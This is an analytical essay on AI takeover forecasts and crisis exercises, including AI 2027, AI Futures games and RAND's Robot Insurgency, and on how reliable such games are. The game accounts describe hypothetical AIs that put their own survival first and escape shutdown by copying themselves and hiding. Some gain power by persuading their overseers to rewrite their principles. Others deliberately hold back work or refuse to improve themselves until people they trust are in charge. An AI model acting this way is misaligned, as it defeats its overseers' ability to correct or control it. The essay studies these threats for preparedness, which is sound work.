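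In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), the journalist Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo whether such a detailed story creates an illusion of certainty, since each added event makes the whole less likely. He agreed and said the chance of literally this scenario happening was "extremely small". If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Kokotajlo said more scenarios would help, because readers would then see a tree of possible futures. His group held a contest to get them, but only about 15 people entered, and he thought most of the entries were poor.

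The date in the title also misled people. When the group published the scenario, it considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to reach human level, but its median forecasts were later. The most likely year can easily fall before the median. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, and 2028 and 2029 a 15 per cent chance each, considers 2027 the most likely year, but their total reaches 50 per cent only at the end of 2029.

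Even before the forecasts were revised, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman programmer that the story places in March 2027. In July 2025 the group changed its model, which pushed the median back by a year and a half, though the group still thought 2027 a serious possibility. In December it replaced a graph because it had generated the original curve incorrectly. Its next big scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, followed in July 2026. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the group now expects AI to take over AI research completely around 2030 if companies keep racing. Qubit reports that the team members put the chance that a misaligned AI drives humanity extinct at between 10 and 30 per cent.

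The later dates matter for planning, but they don't refute the argument, which is about what happens once AIs can do the research. Kokotajlo's forecasting record is also better than most. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he predicted several developments, including American controls on exports of AI chips, though his group says he got many other things wrong. *AI 2027* also predicted how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026, according to one of its co-authors in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). A co-author is not a neutral judge, and the scenario could still be wrong about politics even if it was right about programming.

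In AI 2027, the public sees no AI attack on an outside organisation before the memo leaks in October 2027, and the evidence against Agent-4 consists of test results that experts can dispute. In reality, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a real committee would vote after an incident with a victim. That might make it more cautious, but it might also make it too confident if the next AI has learned to be less obvious.

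### How the exercise works

While writing the parts set in 2027, the group repeatedly stopped to play out what might come next, and it borrowed ideas from those games. *AI 2027* counts "approximately 25" of them. AI Futures Project's *About Us* mentions more than a dozen games with hundreds of people in one place and over 30 games in another. The figure of over 30 probably includes games played too late to influence the scenario. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

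A game usually goes like this:

1. A facilitator describes the world in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy.
2. Each of the 8 to 14 players takes a role. They may play the US President, China, an AI company or Europe, and a single player may represent everyone who works on AI safety.
3. The player who represents the AI rolls dice to determine its values. It may be aligned, misaligned or a mixture.
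4. The players act in rounds of about half an hour, each of which covers a few months. The scenario determines how capable the AI has become by then.
5. The facilitator decides what their actions achieve, and the next round begins.

The group starts its games in April 2027 because it thinks the story is no longer anywhere close to a robust prediction after that. It doubts that governments would make major interventions before then, but expects them to consider extreme measures afterwards. Most games end with a superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated into a third world war.

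The exercise officially lasts four hours, though one player recalls a game of more than six. Four hours leave room for at most eight rounds, or two years if each round covers three months. With 12 players, each would have an average of two and a half minutes per round to explain what they were doing in those three months. The player who recalled the longer game wished the results depended less on quick decisions by whoever was running it.

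In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), Steven Adler describes playing the AI. The dice rolls went badly for the humans. His character wasn't evil, but if forced to choose, it would put its own survival above what was right for humanity. It also grew more capable every round and got better at training its successors. Adler writes that his plans were probably all worse than what an actual superintelligence could come up with. The rules can give the AI any ability, but its plans are limited to what a human player can think of.

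### A shutdown that came too late

The players in the Washington game were very well informed, and included prominent AI thinkers and former senior officials. They also had an unmistakable warning, because the AI openly turned on people. But they took a few months to switch everything off properly, and by then the AI was in hiding.

The players predicted their defeat from the position at that point and did not play out the rest. They largely agreed that the AI would probably find a way to rebuild its power by manipulating people, by hacking, or by some method they hadn't thought of.

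The delay is more instructive than the verdict because weights can leave a data centre within hours, so a shutdown that takes months has to begin before the AI has plans to leave. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee acts while Agent-4 is still in OpenBrain's data centres and has no such plans, so it has weeks to question the copies. The Washington players had much clearer evidence, but they couldn't find the AI to question it.

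### Who can get a pause?

Another player took part in two games with opposite results. In one, which resembled Plan A, the US government was far more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, called "Optimal China", China was the competent and worried country, and the AIs won easily.

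*Introducing Plan A* describes Plan A as a hoped-for scenario in which America makes only good choices while other countries behave as they normally would. In ITmedia's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop developing new models but keep using existing ones. From 2030 they let AI reach the level of the best human experts and hold it there. They allow superintelligence only after 2040, when they can show that it is safe.

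The two games went differently because the countries had different alternatives to a deal. If the talks failed, the United States could go back to a race it was likely to win, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China therefore had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China asked for a pause, it had nothing to offer the American government and the leading company, which weren't afraid of an AI takeover. It couldn't even win over trading partners such as Brazil, which didn't want to oppose the United States. China could make its own AIs safer than America's and put all its resources into catching up in computing power, but neither would make anyone else stop.

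One of the organisers thought China could have pushed harder for an agreement early on. The game starts only about nine months before superintelligence, which leaves little time for diplomacy. The result is therefore less discouraging for a government that starts earlier, but this doesn't remove the imbalance.

Kokotajlo told Sun about a different game, in which players made such treaties easier to trust by having their very capable AIs invent reliable lie detectors for humans. Each government could then test the other's leaders every day and ask whether they knew of any violation, so a country could cheat only if its own leaders didn't know. However, the US President also used the machines to test the loyalty of his own people, and found that many had been pretending to be loyal. This led to a coup and a countercoup, neither of which required a misaligned AI.

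### An AI that breaks few rules

The AI in the "Optimal China" game tended to seek power but had ethical limits. American companies tested it and missed the problem because they mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour that this AI would have avoided anyway. The player who described the game didn't know of any good tests for persuasiveness or a tendency to seek power, since it is hard to build a realistic setting for them.

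The AIs gained influence mainly through advice. Once they were capable enough, every leader needed an AI adviser to keep up with the others, and the AIs exploited the leaders' conflicts. The player concluded that a takeover by persuasion could happen early, when an AI was very persuasive but not yet superhuman. But the facilitator has to decide how persuasive such an AI is in the game, and the player wasn't sure that real ones would be as persuasive.

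Persuasion could make even a rule-following AI dangerous. Suppose an AI has slightly wrong values but obeys its developer's written principles. It advises the people who maintain those principles, and they gradually rewrite them to reflect its views. The AI can then do things that the original principles prevented, without ever breaking a rule.

Obedience caused another problem. The players used OpenAI's published principles as a model, so the AIs put human rights first and then the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. During a power struggle at an American AI company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions. AIs with different instructions often came into conflict.

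A reader of the account thought this pointed to a different future. If models get most of their goals from instructions, the reader argued, the same weights will produce thousands or millions of equally capable AIs with different goals. Someone involved in the game replied that there had been many such AIs, but that computing power was very unevenly distributed. The instances in one company's data centres, which worked together under nearly the same instructions, made up 20 per cent of all AIs at first and a little over half at one point. The five largest groups controlled about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The "single AI" in these games is usually a large group of instances working together in this way.

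That imbalance persisted when missiles hit data centres during the game, and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, became more important. Suppose the world has as many chips as Taiwan makes in 24 months. One month of production adds about 4 per cent to the total. If attacks destroy three quarters of the chips, the same month's production adds about 17 per cent, and whoever receives it can catch up much faster.

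### AIs that won't build their successors

In one of the exercises, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 avoids this problem by solving alignment before it builds Agent-5. That is possible if alignment is hard for ten people but manageable for 300,000 tireless researchers. If it is hard for everyone, a misaligned AI might prefer to stay as it is. Some readers doubted that this reluctance would stop the race, since an AI might reason, as people do now, that another company's AI would go ahead anyway. Another reader replied that people race to build AI largely because they are unsure whether the danger is real, and that AIs which think more clearly would be less unsure.

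Refusal doesn't prove that an AI is misaligned, either. In another game, the Western AI was secretly aligned with human interests. Whenever its owners tried to get more work out of it, it said it was deliberately holding back, which horrified them. The player later said this was meant to ensure a smooth transition. In a third game, the President's administration had taken over the leading American AI company. The AI refused to make itself more capable until people it trusted were in charge, but was willing to sabotage Chinese progress in the meantime. It shared its makers' stated aims but didn't believe the new management did. The person who described that game thought its starting mix of values was unrealistically favourable.

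Shutting down either of those two AIs at the first sign of disobedience would have stopped it from doing something useful. But an AI that simply decides who should run a company is hard to describe as under control.

| Game | Who had leverage | When the warning came | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | People who could switch off data centres | After the AI had openly gone rogue | The shutdown took months, and the players judged that they had lost |
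| US-led pause | The United States | Its government was worried from the start | It obtained a pause, and the humans won |
| "Optimal China" | The United States and its leading AI company | China was worried from the start, but American tests missed the misalignment | China couldn't obtain a pause, and the AIs won |
| Reluctant AIs | The misaligned AIs that would have built the next generation | The account doesn't mention one | The AIs chose not to build superintelligences |

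The players in the Washington game got the clearest warning, but it helped them little. In the game that people won, the strongest country wanted to stop before anything had gone wrong. In "Optimal China", a government with the same fears but fewer chips couldn't persuade anyone to join it.

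## What have crisis exercises with government officials found?

The players in the Washington game knew that an AI had attacked them, but officials in a real crisis might not know who or what was responsible. RAND designed an exercise called Robot Insurgency around that uncertainty. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, held over two months from spring 2025.

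The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the President in a crisis. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who had called the meeting. Each run lasted two hours, required no preparation, and was set in a near future where politics and technology had changed little. An expert described the crisis and answered questions. The players then discussed their options and recommended what the President should do. They then repeated this with news from a week later.

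| Run | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 |

Of the 50 players, only 17 had worked in government, and 11 of them were in the fourth run. The 17 included former deputy secretaries, civil servants from several departments and some military officers. In two of the runs, a few of them played jobs they had direct experience of. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The results therefore show what people who study AI policy would advise at least as much as what officials would do. Findings common to all four runs deserve the most trust, because a group full of officials and a group with only one reached the same conclusions separately.

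### An attacker nobody can identify

In the first turn, someone takes control of self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody tells the players who is responsible.

Players in every run tried to work this out, because their advice depended on it.

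| Suspected attacker | What the players wanted to do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move quickly to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

The players thought these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for China's close help against an AI spreading through both countries' networks.

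How sure should they be before they choose? Let *p* be the chance that China is responsible, *a* the harm from confronting China when it is innocent, and *b* the harm from cooperating with China when it is guilty. If those are the only two choices, confrontation is better only if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *a*, which means *p* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If a needless confrontation would do four times as much harm as misplaced trust, the players should be more than 80 per cent sure of China's guilt before confronting it. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, anything over 50 per cent is enough. Two officials who agree completely about the evidence may therefore give the President opposite advice.

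They could wait for better evidence, but waiting makes the problem worse if the attacker is an AI that is still spreading. If the number of infected machines doubled every day, there would be 128 times as many after a week's investigation. Players in all four runs also worried about further attacks, and said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them towards more aggressive measures. They would therefore be more tempted to confront China while they knew little about the attack, which is when doing so was most likely to be a mistake.

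The categories of suspect also overlap. A Chinese company's model could go rogue without the government's knowledge, or a terrorist could release a model on purpose and lose control of it. The players wanted to be able to find out where an AI agent came from, who owned it, and whether the attack was an accident. If the United States couldn't tell whether an attack was an accident, it might correctly trace the attack to a Chinese model and still retaliate against a government that had lost control of it.

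This is a serious problem for the hope that a smaller disaster would alert people to the danger of rogue AI. Twenty-six deaths and a wave of sabotage would get a government's attention, but if it blamed the wrong culprit, it could move closer to war with the country whose help it needed most. A rogue AI might encourage the mistake. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs deliberately make each government more afraid of the other.

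The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare ways to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These steps would limit the damage while investigators worked, and isolating the right data centres might also deprive a rogue AI of computing power. But Beijing might see a sudden effort to protect American military communications as preparation for war.

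### Learning that it was an AI

A week later, the players receive confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Players in every run now wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their suggestions ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who helped run the exercise, later judged that nuclear explosions in space were probably not a viable option for this purpose. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread so far.

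The players were more confident about what they wished they had prepared. In all four runs, they wanted to switch off the riskiest machines and leave the rest running, but they doubted the government could do it. The government would need to know which robots and control systems were in use, and companies would have to help it reach them. Many machines might come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to help too. A hijacked robot might also ignore an order to stop, so some players wanted physical switches inside the machines.

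In two runs, players also considered what the government could have done before the attack. They raised concerns about the security of shutdown switches and their effect on civil rights. A switch that can stop every delivery robot in a city is useful in an emergency, but a hacker could also use it to create an emergency, and a government could use it against its opponents. Manual switches are much harder to misuse, but somebody has to reach each robot to press them.

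The players also didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first. They started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, such as energy and health care, but it was too broad to identify specific facilities to disconnect, such as a particular pumping station. Disconnecting infrastructure would itself cause harm, and the players wanted estimates of how much. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, because they expected the AI to have damaged some existing systems beyond easy repair.

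The players wanted to capture copies of the AI and study them quickly. Many pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies. The government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks to learn what the AI was doing. Players disagreed about whether the government should build its own team or arrange in advance to borrow the AI companies' experts.

Players in one run noticed that an AI that had spread this far would probably have compromised much of the world's telephone and internet infrastructure, which could undermine most of the others' plans. Officials trying to coordinate a shutdown with manufacturers, or a joint defence with China, might be unable to trust their own calls. Secure communications seem a less ambitious preparation than a hunter AI, but a hunter would be of little use if officials couldn't safely agree on where to send it.

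In every run, the players wanted a confidential channel to China that both sides had already set up and used to discuss this kind of threat. They also wanted ways to deter China and other countries from exploiting the crisis. The two aims are compatible only if Chinese officials already know the Americans well enough to believe that a military warning isn't the start of an attack.

Players disagreed most about the public's role. In the two runs that discussed it, some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines as a form of civil defence. Others replied that civilians might wreck equipment the authorities needed and make the damage worse. Both sides agreed only that the government would need a plan for talking to the public.

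At least some players in every run expected to need AI to defend networks against AI attacks, and they wanted a plan to keep developing it during the crisis. The players in Washington, by contrast, had tried to switch off all AI systems. The difference is partly due to the scenarios, but it also shows that even people who have thought about such emergencies agree little about the defenders' dilemma.

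American officials had begun some of this preparation before RAND's exercise. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gathered more than 50 experts from government and industry for an exercise on AI security incidents, which HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* calls the federal government's first. They spent four hours responding to a simulated security breach involving an AI-enabled system, to help prepare a shared handbook. The exercise was useful practice in exchanging information, but it didn't prepare anyone for an AI that has left its owner's control. AI companies have reportedly rehearsed that case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*.

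### When criminals have the model

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which European officials faced a different opponent. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each of the three sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of their country's cabinet. In total, 45 to 60 officials took part, roughly three times as many as in Robot Insurgency.

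The crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had publicly supported and funded. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards.

The officials had no agreed threshold for when a growing number of cyberattacks became a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding. No AI went rogue in these exercises, but this problem would probably arise before anyone started looking for a culprit, and an AI that spread through many small intrusions might benefit from the same hesitation. Agreeing on thresholds in advance would help, though an AI that knew them could try to stay just below them.

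The government's support for FlowGPT made it harder to act against the developer, because ministers would have had to admit that they had failed to oversee a company they had backed and accept the economic cost of damaging it. They also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's account of the risks. Both problems gave ministers reason to believe good news about the model. Officials suggested using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information from the developer.

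The published model removed most of that leverage. Like an escaped AI, it can't be eliminated just by withdrawing it from the developer's servers. But defenders can download and study a published model, while the players in Robot Insurgency would first have had to capture a copy. Criminals also need to stay out of prison, so the police can stop them in ways that may not work on an AI.

The officials preferred to give specific advice to the organisations most at risk rather than issue a broad warning or keep quiet. A hospital, for example, can act on an instruction to disconnect a particular system but not on an announcement that AI has become dangerous. The officials disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries. They found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. Some saw the crisis as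 a chance to get money and political support for lasting protection, which is the main reason to hope that a warning shot would do some good.

### What happens in a race

Robot Insurgency and the European exercises begin after something has gone wrong. Intelligence Rising is a game that covers the years before that. Players represent the United States, China and technology companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and each team tries to build what the designers call radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

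The main subject was the AI race, and loss of control was only one of the dangers it could bring. The findings are the judgements of the game's three senior facilitators, who were questioned by an independent expert about patterns they had seen across many games.

Teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, leaving several powers, an outcome the facilitators call "winners take all rather than winner takes all". If that happened in reality, no single AI would easily gain a decisive strategic advantage. This outcome supports Christiano's view that technology usually spreads before one group can dominate. But the exercise designers decide how quickly a team in second place can catch up, so we can't infer from the result how long a real lead would last.

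Having several winners did not make the world safe either. Countries usually formed blocs with their own companies, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. This kind of catastrophe can happen without a misaligned AI. The rivalry also gives the leading country a reason to hide its progress and the trailing country a reason to attack while it still can.

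Other patterns in the games would make a rogue AI more likely. Companies told governments that safety was important but often gave it a low priority internally. Theft of model weights, or of the methods used to build models, was among the most common events, and a thief may not have the original developer's safeguards. Attacks on the supply of chips slowed AI development but didn't stop it, and they made the world less stable.

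Cooperation usually came only when governments imposed it. In China this could mean nationalising the companies, while American teams found partnerships between government and industry easier. Government policy tended to be slow and reactive. The facilitators attributed this partly to companies knowing more than governments, which leaves officials dealing with the effects of the last generation of AI while companies build the next.

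Even after signing an agreement to slow down, players had trouble trusting each other and often cheated. Yet games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals. In the AI Futures game that the humans won easily, a worried and competent American government led the agreement. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to think that both democratic and non-democratic governments would need a guarantee of their independence before they signed. They also became much more worried that fear of losing the race could lead to war.

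Both findings make the American players' problem in Robot Insurgency look harder. The players wanted China's help within days, but governments that have spent years racing, stealing from each other and breaking promises may suspect that a sudden claim that a rogue AI is responsible is an excuse to get inside their networks.

### What the exercises have in common

RAND had run 52 such sessions on nine scenarios by the time it published the first results in October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven. He says players spent more than 1,400 hours on them in total, which works out to about 13 or 14 players per session at two hours a session. He describes the aim as preparing for a crisis rather than predicting one.

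RAND has since combined the results of 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. The games used five scenarios: Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula. Players had to plan immediate and longer-term responses to a world in which AI had outpaced the ability to govern it. The synthesis collects the issues they raised and the preparations they thought necessary for a period when public trust, the economy and technical control might all break down. Robot Insurgency isn't one of the five scenarios, so its four runs are separate evidence.

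A second synthesis, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, also covers 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026. Both sets include the Business and Civil Society scenario and span much of the same period, so some games may appear in both, and adding the totals could count them twice.

Other RAND scenarios covered different dangers. In Two Moonshots, China announces a 200-billion-dollar programme to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) within a year. An American company then claims to have built it already and asks Washington for help. In the scenario from *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift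 Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 people dealt with dangers such as the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

| Exercise | Runs | Where the danger came from | What the players found hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Rogue AI agents | Identifying the attacker |
| European exercises | 3 | Criminals using a capable model | Deciding whether they faced a national crisis |
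| Intelligence Rising | 43 | A race between countries and companies | Trusting agreements |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Rival efforts to build advanced AI | Verifying technical claims |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | A Chinese campaign in the United States | Telling protest, foreign influence and attack apart |

The most consistent finding is that governments know too little about the AI systems they have to judge. In Two Moonshots, they had to assess a company's claim of a historic breakthrough, and the European ministers had to rely on a developer's account of its own model. After its economic games, RAND recommended that governments learn to evaluate advanced AI without depending on the companies. In Intelligence Rising, the companies often cared less about safety than they told governments, which suggests why independent evaluation matters. That game had different designers and a different purpose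 from RAND's, which makes the overall finding more convincing.

Players in Europe and the United States also wanted international cooperation in place before a crisis, but players in Intelligence Rising often struggled to achieve it even with years of game time. The Societal Warfare games suggest that coordination can also be difficult within the United States, where state and local officials may be the first to face an attack and may have to respond without clear communication with Washington.

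Attribution was a problem in both Robot Insurgency and Societal Warfare, though the attacker in the second was China. Misattribution is more dangerous when either an AI or a foreign government could be responsible, because officials can't assume that every confusing attack came from an AI. The European officials already knew that criminals were responsible and still had trouble deciding how serious the attacks were, so better attribution alone would not be enough to make a government act in time.

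Some findings come from only one exercise design. Only the officials in Europe had to act against a company that their own government had promoted. Military attacks to stop a rival from using its AI recurred only in Intelligence Rising, where the players had time to fall behind and become desperate. Only the players in Robot Insurgency had to consider an AI's goals, how to talk to it, and what rules the armed forces should follow when fighting it. These questions are the most relevant to the danger of a single rogue AI, but there is the least evidence about them.

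RAND's findings also resemble one another partly because it asks all its players what information, capabilities and plans they would need. People asked that question in a crisis are likely to find something missing. Their lists are useful to officials deciding what to prepare, but they don't show how much each item would help.

Most of these exercises are also designed to explore how people should respond to an AI, not whether the AI would win. In Robot Insurgency, nobody plays the AI. Its designers decided in advance that the agents would spread worldwide within a week, and each run ends with recommendations, before anyone learns whether they would work. So when players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, they were judging an emergency that RAND had designed to be extreme. In future runs, Smith and colleagues may let players identify the attacker quickly or give them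 better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether such preparations lead to better decisions, but someone would still have to work out what the AI would do next.

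## How much can a tabletop exercise prove?

The players in Washington reached a verdict on whether the AI would win. Military planners have long used games to study wars that hadn't happened yet, and some people who study these games have asked how reliable the results are. They tend to value what players notice during a game and to distrust its outcome.

### What players can learn

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Robert Rubel, then head of the US Naval War College's wargaming department, uses a scale from the analyst John Hanley to sort problems by what people don't know about them. An engineer designing a bridge knows the materials and the formulas. A navy hunting a submarine doesn't know where it is, but can calculate the odds for each area of ocean. In a contest between rivals, the result depends on what each chooses. Problems with "structural indeterminacy" are at the far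 end of the scale, where people may not know how events unfold, how much time they have or what the other side believes. Many problems in war are of this kind, as is a crisis with a rogue AI.

Games suit such problems because they don't require a complete theory. Rubel calls their results indicative. A game can suggest that something is possible, or that one thing probably causes another, but somebody has to judge whether that would hold outside the game.

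Edward Parson, a Harvard scholar of environmental policy, came to a similar view in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (1996). He recommends games for new problems where experts are still working out which questions to ask, and warns against using them to predict events or test hypotheses. In one of his examples, a crisis game about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, a military planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much usable jet fuel as people had thought, because households cooked with kerosene, which is an acceptable substitute.

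Anyone could check that discovery by finding out how much kerosene there was, so it didn't matter whether the rest of the game was realistic. AI exercises can produce checkable findings too. If players discover that nobody knows how long it would take to switch off the world's data centres, officials can find out, but they can't check in the same way whether a hidden superintelligence would win.

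Games can also reveal the incentives built into a situation. *Whispers from Wargames About the Gray Zone*, in War on the Rocks, calls game results ambiguous because real outcomes depend on human choices, but considers them useful when they expose such incentives. The two AI Futures games about a pause are a good example. China failed to get a pause because it had nothing to offer a leading country that wasn't afraid, and a reader can judge that reasoning without having been at the game.

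Parson is more doubtful about games that try to teach decision-makers how a problem works. According to *Parson* (2007), a blog post about his chapter "What Can You Learn from a Game?", he thinks this presumes that the designers have understood something true and important, and that players don't know of practical factors that matter more. The organisers of AI games often want to teach. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that one of the two purposes of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. This isn't dishonest, but players who leave more worried have mainly learned what the designers believe, and they need other evidence to know whether the designers are right.

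### What 25 defeats would show

Suppose, contrary to fact, that humans had lost every one of 25 AI Futures games. If they have a chance *p* of winning each game, the chance that they lose all 25 is (1 − *p*)²⁵. To find the highest value of *p* that is reasonably compatible with such a record, statisticians usually look for the value that would produce it only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11.3 per cent

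A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. After *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*, or 12 per cent for 25 games. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

The limit applies only to games played under the same rules. Imagine an observer who thinks there is an even chance that the rules match the world, and who would give humans a 50 per cent chance if they don't. After 25 defeats, the observer should put humanity's chance at no more than about

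0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 50% = 31%

After 250 defeats, the figure falls to about 26 per cent. More games can't bring it below 25 per cent, because they don't test whether the rules are right.

The calculation also requires the games to be independent. If the same facilitator runs them all and many of the same people play, 25 games may provide little more evidence than five would. Five defeats in five games are compatible with a human chance of winning as high as 45 per cent.

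Rubel describes a large military organisation that ignored this problem. It combined the results of many war games and gave more weight to whatever came up most often. But it mainly collected the comments of senior experts, and organisers kept inviting the same experts, who kept making the same comments. He advises against attaching any significance to how often something happens across games with different designs. In an example he invents, a type of warship sinks in two games and so seems vulnerable, but in one of them the umpires sank the ships on purpose to see how the players would handle the reports.

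Some patterns in AI games have a similar explanation. Most AI Futures games end with a superintelligence, for example, but the scenario sets how capable the AI becomes in each round.

### How the design shapes the result

A game can't test a speed of progress that its designers have chosen. Rubel watched people make this kind of mistake at a Naval War College game in 2000. In the scenario, war was imminent and the players would suffer catastrophic losses unless they acted very fast. A small group of experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly and aggressively. The players struck first and won decisively, and the official conclusion was that computer networks that speed up command are highly beneficial. Rubel thought the leaders had behaved too unrealistically for the game to support any such conclusion.

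The person playing the AI introduces a different error. Adler, who once played it, thought a real superintelligence would have had better plans than his. Weaker plans alone would make the games understate the danger, but the facilitator can make the opposite mistake by letting them succeed too easily. Suppose a real superintelligence could find a plan with a 50 per cent chance of success, while the player thinks of one with only a 10 per cent chance. If the facilitator rules that the player's plan succeeds because the AI is supposed to be formidable, the game still overstates the AI's chance of winning.

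Rubel distinguishes games decided by fixed rules from games decided by umpires. He thinks umpired games can reveal relationships and flaws in plans but "cannot be used to see 'who would win'", partly because umpires often steer a game towards the situation its organisers want to study. The AI Futures exercise is largely an umpired game. Its organisers could reply that nobody knows the true rules for a contest with a superintelligence, so a rulebook would only be a list of guesses. But other people could inspect those guesses and change them one at a time, which they can't do with a facilitator's intuition.

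The people playing humans can distort the result too. Rubel finds that players are more aggressive than they would be in life, because nobody will really die and they don't have to live with the consequences after the game. Shutting down every server in the world is easier when no hospital will actually lose its records. Some roles are also hard to play convincingly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even American players have trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

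Players are rarely a random sample. Someone who gives up an afternoon to play out an AI takeover probably takes the idea more seriously than most people do. This matters little for a finding such as the slow shutdown, which emerged during play. It matters much more for the Washington players' final verdict of defeat, because they reached it by discussing the position after the game had stopped. Rubel mentions that insiders call a discussion that passes for a game a BOGSAT, or "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". In his view, an event whose only data are the participants' opinions isn't a true war game. By that standard, the verdict of defeat was a product of discussion rather than a war game result.

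Outsiders can seldom check either. One player who described two AI Futures games couldn't reveal who else took part, or even which role the player had, because of the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Parson thinks such protection makes participants more willing to try out incomplete ideas, but it also prevents readers from knowing whether the person playing the President had ever worked in a government. RAND published a report on all four runs of Robot Insurgency, while much of the public information about the AI Futures games comes from individual players. People are also more likely to write about a surprising game than a dull one, so the games with published accounts may not be typical.

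### What the Washington verdict assumes

In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a player gives the fullest account of the Washington game. The verdict that people lost despite shutting everything down depends on at least six premises.

| Premise | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The AI copied itself elsewhere before the shutdown was complete | No AI is left to fight |
| A few computers can run it at close to full ability | The hidden AI is slow or much less capable, and people probably win |
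| Investigators can't find all the copies | People delete them and win |
| The AI can acquire money, helpers and hardware without getting caught | The AI survives but stays weak |
| People have no AIs able to oppose it | Uncertain, because the defenders may be too weak or may be disloyal |
| People don't use the time to protect what the AI would attack | Uncertain, because nobody knows how much protection is enough |

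The player partly blames the fifth premise, and recalls that everyone behaved as if they had plenty of time to build better AIs. Leaving the existing AIs on would have changed the game but might not have reversed its result.

A faster shutdown would have reversed the outcome only if it had come before the AI escaped, so even completing the shutdown in a week might have made no difference.

The second premise most clearly decides the result, because changing it alone would probably save the humans even if they did everything else just as slowly. Suppose the AI needs 1,000 specialised chips to think as well and as fast as it did before the shutdown, and its hidden copy has only ten. If the copy can run at all, it thinks at about a hundredth of its former speed, so a day's work takes more than three months. At that speed, the AI would find it hard to outmanoeuvre everyone while investigators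 look for it and companies guard the remaining chips.

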